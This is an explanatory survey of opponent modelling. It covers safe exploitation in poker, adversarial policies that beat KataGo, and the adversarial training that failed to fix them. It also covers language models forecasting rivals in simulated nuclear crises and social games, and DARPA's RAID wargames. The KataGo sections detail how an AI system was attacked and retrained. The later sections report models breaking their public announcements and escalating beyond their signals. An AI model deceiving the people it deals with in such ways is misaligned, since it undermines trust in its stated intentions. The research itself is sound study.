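### Exploiting an opponent without added risk

In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) worked out when a program can deviate from minimax play and still keep its guarantee. Jeary and Turrini recount that Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, then disproved their conjecture.

Let v be the value of the game, the average payoff that minimax play guarantees. The opponent gives a gift when it plays a strategy that is not a best response to at least one of our equilibrium strategies. If we play that equilibrium strategy, the opponent does worse than it had to, so we earn more than v. Safe exploitation is possible when the opponent gives such gifts.

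In ordinary matching pennies, Blue's only equilibrium strategy is to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Every choice Red makes does equally well against that strategy, so the game has no gifts, and Blue cannot exploit even a strong habit of Red's without taking a risk.

Now suppose there is also a mountain track. Blue never ambushes it, but it wrecks so many trucks that Blue gains half a point whenever Red uses it. As before, Blue gains a point for a correct ambush and loses one for a wrong ambush, and v is 0. A Red commander who takes the mountain track is making a gift of 0.5. Blue keeps a running count k of what it has received, starting from zero:

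k(t+1) = k(t) + u(σ(t), a(t)) − v

Here σ(t) is the strategy Blue used on night t, a(t) is what Red did, and u is Blue's average payoff for that pair. Blue may use any strategy whose worst case is at most k below v. After two mountain nights k is 1, so Blue can ambush the northern road with certainty. If Red goes south, Blue loses a point and k returns to zero. Blue has then lost nothing overall and goes back to tossing a coin. If Red goes north, k rises to 2 and Blue can keep ambushing the northern road. Guessing correctly on a coin-tossing night doesn't change k, because u is an average over both outcomes of the coin toss.

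In poker, the program cannot see everything the opponent would have done with other cards. The algorithm that Jeary and Turrini adapt therefore cautiously assumes that the opponent played the best strategy consistent with the visible cards and actions.

Under this accounting, Red gains nothing overall by baiting Blue. It can still play badly at first to draw Blue into a deviation, but it has to lose at least as much in gifts as it can win back afterwards. This protection assumes that points are interchangeable. If Red can sacrifice ten minor convoys to get one decisive convoy through, the score has to reflect the difference in their value, or Blue can break even on points and still lose the campaign.

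The guarantee also requires Blue to know v and an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for full-sized poker. Jeary and Turrini replace v with the worst-case payoff of the program's existing approximate strategy. A program that follows their method does no worse on average than that worst case, so the guarantee is useful only if the existing strategy is good.

Other researchers accept a little risk to exploit more. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) gives the program a fixed risk allowance, ρ. Every plan it uses, including plans meant only to probe the opponent, must have a worst-case value no more than ρ below that of the starting strategy. The program doesn't have to wait for gifts from the opponent, but in the worst case it could give up ρ on every hand. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combines minimax play with regret minimisation,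 and proves that a learner can exploit poor strategies in repeated zero-sum games with "essentially no expected risk".

### StratFormer and its twelve opponents

A guarantee doesn't determine how much a program will earn. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) measured earnings in Leduc Hold'em, a tiny form of poker with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one card, bets, sees one shared card and bets again. The game is small enough that researchers can compute a near-exact equilibrium and the best response to any opponent.

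StratFormer is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Caen and colleagues first trained it to imitate the equilibrium strategy, then to predict opponents' actions from running counts of how often they folded, called and raised in various situations. Finally, the researchers trained it to play best responses, while pushing it back towards equilibrium play more strongly when the opponent had fewer weaknesses.

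The 50 training opponents were versions of the equilibrium player distorted to have a habit, such as raising too much. For the test, the researchers made twelve new opponents, one for each of six habits at each of two strengths. In each of three trials, StratFormer played 3,000 hands against every new opponent, and the equilibrium strategy played the same deals for comparison. The table gives StratFormer's gain over the equilibrium strategy in big blinds per hand, a standard unit of poker stakes.

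| Opponent's habit | Mild version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Raises wildly | +0.173 | +0.821 |
| Plays many hands, raises often | −0.020 | +0.193 |
| Avoids raising | −0.058 | +0.139 |
| Plays few hands, mostly calls | +0.071 | +0.046 |
| Folds too often | −0.021 | +0.084 |
| Calls too often | −0.171 | +0.013 |

The average gain was 0.106, but nearly two thirds of it came from the one opponent that raised most wildly. Without that opponent, the average is about 0.04. Against that opponent, the best response would have earned 1.26 a hand, while StratFormer earned 0.84 and the safe equilibrium strategy earned only 0.02.

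StratFormer's worst result came against the opponent that called slightly too often. Caen and colleagues suspect that the program bluffed too much against a player who rarely folded. They conclude that it has to learn which counter-strategy to use against an opponent, as well as predict that opponent accurately. Against the equilibrium player, StratFormer did 0.05 worse per hand than the equilibrium strategy did. They consider this loss small, but it is about half of the average gain, so a user who expected to meet strong opponents fairly often might be better off with the equilibrium strategy.

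None of the twelve opponents changed its habits during a match. Caen and colleagues leave tests against human players and opponents who shift their strategy to future work. StratFormer keeps running counts from the first hand, so a player who raised wildly for 300 hands and then tightened up would still look wild for some time. The results therefore measure how well the program exploits an opponent's fixed habits, but not how much it would lose to an opponent who faked them.

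### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and before each move the program searches through possible continuations. "Visits" measure the amount of search. KataGo learned by playing itself, and its search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way KataGo does.

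Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a player they call an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but could not see the network's internal values. The adversary thus had a good model of KataGo, while KataGo had no model of the adversary.

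In training, the adversary first learned to lure KataGo into passing too early, since a Go game ends when both players pass. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. This success depended heavily on the computer scoring rules, which gave KataGo no points for territory that still contained the adversary's stones. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

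They trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a weakness that had nothing to do with passing. It coaxes KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, which KataGo fails to recognise as being in danger. The adversary also beat KataGo with the patch removed:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
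| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search helped, but not enough to be a practical defence, since ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training this adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

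The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it, but it can defeat KataGo. KataGo's excellent record against strong players had not revealed this weakness. In a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its own chances stayed above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the stones.

People could use the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied records of the adversary's games and then played by hand on a public server against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the researchers. Pelrine won more than 90 percent of the games. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the same idea against several other leading Go programs.

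Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before their automated search found it. Once it was known, a person who understood the idea could use it on programs the adversary had never trained against. The adversary won only 6.1 percent of its games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, but Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, a setting at which it is normally far stronger than human players. Keeping a program private may therefore offer limited protection if an opponent can practise on a similar public one.

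### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where the trap was already under way. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a program practises on examples of the attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network with only modest search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, using about half as much computation as it had needed originally. The adversary then won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same trap.

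Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed KataGo's adversarial training for another year and tried two further defences. The first was a nine-round arms race in which they repeatedly trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The second was a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. The convolutional network builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. A vision transformer is not built around small neighbourhoods.

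| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | New "gift" trick | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Ring trap | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | Ring trap | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
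| Nine-round arms race | Newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring trap | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" trick, KataGo gives up two stones as though it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the defenders different amounts of search. They do show that the arms race helped the defender. The new adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits made almost no progress at 4,096, even after long training. But the last adversary in the series still won 42 percent at 65,536 visits, with about a quarter of the computing power that had gone into the defender.

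Tseng and colleagues found that it was easy to defend against any one fixed attack. After each round of the arms race, KataGo usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. It then lost to a variant of the attack with a differently shaped ring or a different group of stones inside it. Human players find these variants about equally easy to handle, because a person who has understood the trap once recognises it in other shapes. KataGo evidently learned something narrower from its training. Finding new attacks to train on also took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

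A minimax strategy would have no such weakness, and idealised versions of self-play converge on one, but KataGo's self-play did not. Both papers suggest that other training methods might do better, including counterfactual regret minimisation and methods that maintain a population of differing opponents. Tseng and colleagues also mention defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. They attacked only frozen programs, so it remains unclear how much harder it would be to beat one that keeps updating. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

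### From the board to a real opponent

Games suit this kind of research because their rules give a machine "a sharply limited environment" and a clearly defined goal, as Shannon wrote in *Computers and Automata* (1953). Researchers can therefore score a program exactly and repeat a trial as often as they like. Caen and colleagues could deal the same cards to two strategies to see which did better, and could calculate the maximum possible winnings against each opponent. Researchers cannot rerun a battle with the same weather and enemy commander to test a different forecast.

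It is hard to say whether games make forecasting look better or worse than it would be in a war. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should favour the defender. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, the program is far better than any human, and everyone trains for an opponent who wants to win. They argue that if a defence fails in Go, it will probably be harder to make one work in an open-ended setting. But the attackers also had the advantage of practising against an exact copy of KataGo for as long as they could pay for the computing, with no other penalty for losing. An army trying to fool an enemy's forecasting software may never see the software and may get only a few attempts.

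Games also fix what each side wants. A poker program can assume that its opponent wants chips, so it only has to estimate how the opponent plays. The raiders in the previous section profited because Blue also had to infer what they valued. An enemy may change its aims halfway through a war, or accept heavy losses to impress an ally. A program that had learned only from games with fixed payoffs could not represent either case.

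Poker players know the full range of possibilities for the cards they can't see. A Leduc player who holds a king, for example, knows that the other player has one of the five remaining cards. Blue, however, may not know that Red has bought a ferry and can move supplies by river. The minimax guarantee covers only the moves Blue has listed, so if Red uses the river, Blue will intercept nothing even if it randomises perfectly between the northern and southern roads.

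## Language models as forecasters of opponents in games and simulated crises

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. It can read a briefing on an opponent's history, aims and leader, and write a forecast in ordinary language. A poker program can't do this, and a statistical model like Blue's needs a log of past nights. Language models are therefore tempting when records of the opponent are scarce. Researchers have tested them mostly in games, often with another language model as the opponent.

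### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has more warheads, and State Beta has a much larger army.

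In each turn, both models go through three phases:

1. **Reflection.** The model assesses the situation, its rival's credibility and its own skill at forecasting.
2. **Forecast.** It names the action it expects from its rival and gives its confidence.
3. **Decision.** It issues a public signal of what it intends to do, then chooses an action, which may be different.

Neither model sees the other's signal or action until both have chosen, so a signal can't affect the rival's choice in the same turn. But it helps build a reputation, because each model can see what its rival signalled and did over the previous five turns.

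The models choose from 30 actions. Payne scores each action from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and hides the scores from the models. The side with the higher-scoring action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game outright. Nuclear-level actions carry a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that pushes the action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knows it was accidental.

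Excluding games between copies of the same model, Claude won 8 of its 12 games, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. Deadlines made a large difference. Without a deadline, Claude won all 6 of its games and GPT-5.2 lost all 4. When the game ended after a fixed number of turns, between 12 and 20, GPT-5.2 won 6 of 8 and Claude won 2 of 6.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

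Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling and suggests that training may be responsible. A simpler explanation is the scoring rule, which gives territory to whichever side escalates further. A side that concedes nearly always loses territory, and the models had the results of earlier turns, which showed this pattern. The tournament is therefore weak evidence that the same models would advise a real government to use nuclear weapons.

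### How accurate the forecasts were

Payne compared each forecast with what the rival then did, using the hidden scores.

| Forecasting model | Average error | Average tendency | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

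Payne considers the models generally accurate but doesn't compare them with a simple rule such as "the rival will repeat its last action". Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether an error of 85 points shows any skill. GPT-5.2's actions averaged 78 points in games without a deadline, so a rival might have scored well by forecasting a conventional attack, worth 80 points, every turn.

Another problem is that the scores are unevenly spaced, so a 50-point margin treats errors inconsistently. Large military exercises score 40 and a full-scale conventional assault scores 80, so a model that forecasts exercises and faces an assault is still "within 50 points". Between a nuclear demonstration (250) and a final nuclear warning (950), neighbouring actions are at least 100 points apart, so a forecast that is off by one step counts as a miss. The three models also faced different rivals and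 different numbers of deadline games, which makes their results hard to compare.

The most serious errors Payne describes happened in games with deadlines, though not always near the end. In one 12-turn game, Claude was about one point from outright victory on turn 11 and forecast that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike on Claude's cities and won. In another game, on turn 5 of a possible 15, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real attack, but still forecast only a threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, and an accident turned it into all-out war.

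Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether it did so on purpose. In one such game, its written reasons for escalating were that it was behind and that there was "no future turn to recover". This looks more like an ordinary change in behavior than strategic deviation, since GPT-5.2 would have had the same reason to escalate if nobody had been predicting it. Both sides knew the deadline, so a forecaster could have allowed for it. It is unclear how much accuracy fell overall in games with deadlines, because the paper's main text attributes the error figures to games without deadlines, while its appendix attributes them to the whole tournament.

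The models also misread their rivals' accidents as evidence of intent. After one of Claude's accidents, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". Accidents occurred in 46 turns, and no model ever told its rival that an escalation had been unintended.

### What an announcement reveals about the next move

In Payne's tournament, a model's action was within 50 points of its signal on 75 percent of turns for GPT-5.2, 72 percent for Claude and 50 percent for Gemini. How closely Claude followed its signals seemed to depend on the level of the action. It matched them in 84 percent of its low-level actions but went beyond them in 70 percent of its mid-level actions and 60 percent of its high-level ones. Payne concludes that Claude's signals worked as a minimum and that its rivals failed to notice.

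The rivals may have had less to notice than these figures suggest. The percentages are calculated among actions of a given level, but a forecaster has to predict the action from the signal. If a player signals 100 every turn but jumps to 300 on one turn in ten, all of its mid-level actions (the 300s) exceed its signals. A rival who believes every signal will still predict the action correctly 90 percent of the time.

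In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied announcements on a larger scale. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick in six games, each with five players and ten rounds. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action. They ran 20 trials of each of 126 combinations of game and players, which produced about 126,000 decisions.

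No model was consistently honest or dishonest. When every player in a group was the same model, Claude kept all its announcements in a game that rewards coordinated effort, but broke 62 percent of them in a game where one player has to volunteer to take a loss for the group. GPT-5.2 broke between 15 and 97 percent of its announcements, and Llama between 10 and 99 percent. An opponent's record of honesty in one kind of situation may therefore be little help in predicting its honesty in another.

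A player's announcements can help predict its choices even if it usually breaks them. With two options, announcements are least useful when the player keeps them half the time. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal, although everyone would be better off if they all ordered the cheap one. GPT-5.2 usually announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, while Llama usually announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. Both broke more than 96 percent of their announcements, so anyone who had noticed could have predicted their orders almost perfectly by reversing what they announced.

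A model's habits could also change quickly. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke all its announcements in the first round but only 6 percent in the second, so a forecaster who had learned to expect the opposite of what it announced would then have been wrong almost every time. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 broke 10 percent of its announcements in the first round and over 30 percent by the fifth.

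In the games where models broke the most announcements, their private plans had already described the deviation more than 90 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces a model's choice. A real opponent would also keep its plan hidden.

When Shi and colleagues mixed the models, Llama tended to act as though the others' announcements were binding. A single Llama among four Claude players earned an average of 0.02 points per round in the Diner's Dilemma, while each Claude earned 2.62. Llama did slightly worse, at −0.10, when it announced last, after receiving announcements from all the other players, who had a reason to mislead it.

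### Telling opponents apart

In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also could not represent meaningful differences between opponents, which is a serious weakness because forecasting intent requires predicting different behavior from a cautious commander than from a reckless one.

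The models in Payne's tournament described their rivals differently, and Payne says that these descriptions emerged "organically". At least one probably came from the briefing on State Beta's leader instead. On turn 3 of a game, GPT-5.2 described Gemini as given to "erratic, dramatic gestures" and as having a "dangerously high risk tolerance", which is nearly the same wording as the briefing. Other remarks, such as GPT-5.2's observation that Claude often escalated beyond its stated intent, are better evidence for Payne's claim because the briefing did not contain that information.

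Rock-paper-scissors gives a cleaner test, because a player can only win consistently by finding a pattern in the opponent's moves. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used records of 411 people who had each played 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs. Some programs followed a fixed rule on 90 percent of moves, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's previous move. Others, like Shannon's machine, looked for patterns in the player's moves. Four language models then played 20 games of 300 rounds against each program.

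Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against the fixed rules, mainly because they found the patterns sooner, though people eventually reached similar win rates. A smaller model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the game went on, and neither people nor models could exploit the most complicated fixed rule. Wang and colleagues note that a 2024 study of older models found GPT-4 worse than people at a similar game and GPT-3.5 no better than chance. The finding that models can't distinguish between opponents therefore seems out of date, at least for simple patterns.

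Wang and colleagues also used an automated search to find short programs that predicted each player's choices. The program that best balanced accuracy and simplicity in describing people kept three tallies, one each for how often the opponent had played rock, paper and scissors. The programs for the two Gemini models kept nine tallies, which recorded what the opponent played after each of its own previous moves, and the program for GPT 5.1 kept 27. Tallies of what follows each move would detect the alternating pattern that Red used to beat follow-the-leader.

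None of these short programs accounted for an opponent that was also predicting the player. Consistent with this, people and models mostly did worse against opponent programs that adapted to them. The short programs fit the data, but the players may have chosen their moves in some other way. Still, the results suggest that the models are good at finding an opponent's habits and much weaker when the opponent is also looking for habits in their play.

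*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) tested seven models at a poker table, where they had to read several opponents at once. The models played 50 tournaments of 20 hands each. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 15,730 chips and Grok 4 gained 3,705. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-max and Kimi K2 lost chips.

Singla and colleagues also scored the models from 0 to 1 on nine skills. Grok 4 had the highest score for reading opponents, 0.46. This score combines how differently a model played against different opponents with how specific its written comments about them were, as judged by other language models. A specific comment can be wrong, so the score doesn't show how often the models read their opponents correctly. Another skill, "prediction accuracy", covers a model's statements about its own hand, its chances of winning and the range of possible hands, but not forecasts of opponents'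 moves. No people took part, so the experiment can't show how 0.46 compares with a human player's score.

Notes from earlier tournaments did not clearly help the models. In ten paired sessions per model, notes raised GPT's result by about 115 chips per session and lowered Kimi's by about 109 and Claude's by about 43, but all three differences could be due to chance. A longer record of an opponent helps only if the model can tell which parts still apply.

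### Models as stand-ins for people

A language model playing a foreign leader has to choose as a person would, which is a separate skill from playing well. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with groups of students at US universities in four crisis exercises. The models were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and Qwen. The exercises covered the Arctic, the Middle East, a wildfire in the United States, and tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan. For each country or organisation, the students chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a list of three to six options. The models received the same briefings and options.

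In the first round, Grok picked the same action as the students 25 percent of the time and Gemini 54 percent, with the other models in between. In the second round, the models matched the students only 16 to 33 percent of the time. Picking at random from three to six options would give a match 17 to 33 percent of the time, so the second-round agreement was no better than chance.

Gemini matched the students on 34 of 63 decisions in the first round and 15 of 45 in the second. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people diverge as a scenario becomes more complicated. But the wildfire exercise, where agreement was highest, had only one round, and its absence alone would lower the second-round average. In the extreme case, if Gemini matched the students on all 18 wildfire decisions, it matched them on 16 of the other 45 first-round decisions, so the wildfire exercise could account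 for almost all of Gemini's decline, although the true share is probably smaller.

The models were not uniformly more aggressive than the students. Everyone chose harsher actions in the second round, but Gemini and Claude escalated most, ChatGPT stayed fairly steady and the students fell in between. The models' written reasons emphasised stability and cooperation and contained little reasoning about adversaries. These results, together with GPT-5.2's change of behaviour in games with deadlines, suggest that the aggression Lamparth and colleagues reported in 2024 depends heavily on the model and the scenario. According to Payne, Rivera and colleagues also found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The newer comparison used students, though, so it can't show whether current models are still more aggressive than national security experts.

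Economists often use a guessing game to study how people reason about each other. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 picks 33. One who expects others to reason this way picks 22, and further steps lead towards zero. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, calls the number of steps a player's level. People's guesses average about 37 but are spread over several levels.

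Teo tested six sizes of an open model, Qwen 2.5, in this game and in a ten-round game where four players decide how much to pay into a shared fund. The study covered 360 combinations of settings, including model size and the amount of randomness in the output. In the guessing game, each model's answers clustered around one or two numbers. More randomness widened the cluster but did not reproduce the human mixture of levels. Repeatedly asking one model the same question is therefore a poor way to sample the range of possible leaders.

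In the shared-fund game, people become disillusioned and contribute about 0.9 tokens less each round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average, and even the largest model generally contributed its usual amount in a final round known in advance. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning that suits the type of game and do not update it during play.

This conclusion probably doesn't extend to the strongest models. The largest model in the study has 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the study is a working draft by a single author. Teo cites a benchmark in which more capable models stopped cooperating in the last round, and GPT-5.2 reacted to deadlines in the nuclear crisis. But stronger models can differ from people in another way. In a 2025 experiment that Teo also cites, frontier models guessed around 18 in the guessing game, about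 half the human average. A model simulating a leader might therefore reason too logically to predict what the real leader would do.

### From a plausible leader to an accurate forecast

Press reports describe an intelligence agency tool that lets analysts question simulated foreign leaders. Analysts could use such a tool to look for options nobody had considered, which only requires plausible answers. To treat the answers as forecasts, the agency would need to know how often the real leaders did what the simulated ones said they would, and it can't learn that from how convincing the conversations are.

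Payne's tournament illustrates that a plausible simulation of a leader isn't necessarily an accurate forecast. In one scenario, about a test of alliances, every model received the same descriptions of the two leaders. When Claude played Gemini, the crisis escalated to strategic nuclear threats and ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played Claude, it peaked at a nuclear attack on a military base. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration", even after 40 turns. Payne found reasoning in all three models that a scholar of international relations would recognise. An analyst might find each of these simulated leaders believable, but they behaved so differently that they can't all be good forecasts of the same person. An agency that changed its model supplier could therefore get a different forecast of the same leader.

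The accuracy figures from the tournament measure how well language models predict other language models, so they don't solve this problem. Models from different companies learn from overlapping text, which may make them easier for each other to predict than people are. The evidence for this is mixed. When Solopova and colleagues added the students to a comparison of the models, agreement fell only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Wang and colleagues found a clearer gap in rock-paper-scissors, where the program that best described people was significantly worse at predicting the models, and the programs that best described the models were worse at predicting people.

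The simulated leaders' decisions also can't be checked against real ones, because the states in Payne's crises are invented. Past crises have known outcomes, but a language model's training data probably describes them. If a model playing Nikita Khrushchev in October 1962 withdraws the missiles from Cuba, it may be repeating history. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking about events that have not happened yet. Past crises offer little evidence about nuclear war anyway, since, as Payne points out, no crisis between great powers has ever led to the use of nuclear weapons.

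Payne argues that simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning, and doesn't propose that language models make nuclear decisions. To test a tool that imitates a particular leader, an agency could record the simulated answer before each of the leader's real decisions and score it afterwards. It could then compare the tool's scores with those of its own analysts' forecasts and of the rule that the leader will do the same as last time.

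A good score would still be provisional. If the tool runs on a commercial model, the foreign leader's staff can probably buy access to the same model, give it a public biography of their leader and ask what he will do next. Their version would lack the agency's secret information, but its answer might be close enough to show them what the agency expects.

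## Wargame experiments that set software against a human staff

Between 2004 and 2008, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) programme, which funded software that predicted what an enemy would do next in a street battle. Experienced wargamers played the enemy. In the first experiments, the same commander fought each battle twice, once with the software's advice and once with advice from four people. The researchers therefore had an exact record of the enemy's actions and could compare the software's results with those of the human advisers.

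Tests of an earlier tool, CADET, show why it was worth bringing in a live opponent. Kott and Ownby describe how CADET turned a commander's sketch of an attack into a plan of up to 500 detailed actions. Nine officers graded plans for five scenarios without knowing whether CADET or Army officers had written them. On a ten-point scale, CADET averaged 4.2 and the officers 4.4, a difference far smaller than the spread in the grades. A plan took a CADET user about 0.4 person-hours, while a human staff typically needed 16.

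CADET did not look ahead when it planned. When it added an action, such as one unit passing through another's lines, it looked up a likely enemy reaction, such as artillery fire, and then a reply to that reaction. It could not reason about deception. Its plans still seemed to counter enemy moves well in advance, and the judges never complained that it neglected the enemy. Kott and Ownby call this apparent foresight "largely an illusion". Experienced officers reading a plan on paper could not tell stock reactions from a forecast of what this enemy would do.

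### How RAID made its predictions

*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two main components. The Adversarial Reasoning Module predicted what the enemy, Red, would do, and the Deception Reasoning Module looked for signs that Red was misleading Blue.

One part of the adversarial module estimated the mood and goals of each enemy team. It used a Bayesian belief network, which represents how likely certain emotions, goals and actions are to occur together. As a team moved, the program adjusted its estimate to fit the team's actions so far, then simulated many copies of the team to project what it might do next. A second part predicted movements by searching through moves and countermoves for both sides. A battle in a city allows too many sequences to check them all, so a few general rules limited the search to promising ones. Red's best move depends on Blue's, so the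 search also produced recommendations for Blue.

The deception module used several methods. One compared the resources Red would use on a deception with what Red would gain if Blue believed it. In the convoy example, this would mean comparing the fuel used by an empty convoy with the benefit to Red of Blue setting its ambush on the wrong road.

RAID depended more on search and built-in knowledge than on learning. Its developers gave it maps that included doors and windows, tables of weapon ranges and vehicle speeds, and models of tactics. It adjusted its estimates to Red's behaviour during a game, and the developers planned to refine some deception rules through automated learning. But it had no large log of past battles that Red could poison or make obsolete. An enemy would have had to look for tactics the developers had left out. RAID's results are therefore only indirect evidence about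 models that learn mostly from records.

### The paired games of 2005

DARPA ran two experiments with RAID in 2005. Blue had five armoured vehicles and 18 infantry teams of four soldiers each, and Red had 20 teams of three insurgents each. Each game took about two hours and covered one square kilometre of a simulated city. Blue's missions included defending a group of buildings and rescuing the crew of a crashed aircraft. Human players moved the teams, and an Army simulation program calculated who could see whom, who fired and who was hit.

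Five wargamers who knew the usual tactics of urban insurgents made up the red cell and could use any tactics they liked. The Blue commander got predictions and recommendations either from RAID or from a staff of two operations and two intelligence specialists. The games were played in pairs, one with RAID and one with the staff, and both had the same commander, mission and starting positions. The organisers left several days between the two games and varied which came first, so that RAID would not always benefit from the commander's practice. They did not tell the red cell whether it was facing RAID or the staff, and its members could not work it out.

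RAID's clearest advantage was in predicting where Red's teams would go over the next 30 minutes. On average, the staff's predictions were about twice as far off as RAID's. In some games, RAID predicted the locations of 19 of the 20 teams to within one building, so a team might pass a building on one side when RAID had predicted the other.

RAID also recognised demoralised teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner than the staff did. The organisers had told certain Red players to act out these emotions. In one game, RAID labelled a team on Blue's flank "cowardly", so the commander left the flank as it was and kept advancing, and the team never attacked.

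The red cell attempted nine feints. RAID identified four and the staff identified three, a difference that Ownby and Kott acknowledge is not statistically significant. They do not say how many false alarms RAID or the staff raised, which matters because a program that called every movement a feint would have caught all nine.

Each game also received an overall score based on Blue's progress, its losses, civilian harm and the number of insurgents killed. RAID had the higher score in 11 of 18 pairs. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff.

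### How much of the lead could be luck

Ownby and Kott write of "statistically significant evidence" that RAID's predictions were as accurate and effective as those of the staff, and on average more effective. The scores give little support to the second part. If RAID and the staff were equally good, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the probability of RAID winning at least 11 of 18 would be

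[C(18,11) + C(18,12) + … + C(18,18)] / 2¹⁸ = 63,004 / 262,144 ≈ 0.24

C(18,11) is the number of ways to choose which 11 pairs RAID wins. An equally good program would do at least this well about 24 percent of the time. RAID would have needed 13 wins to bring that probability below the usual 5 percent threshold.

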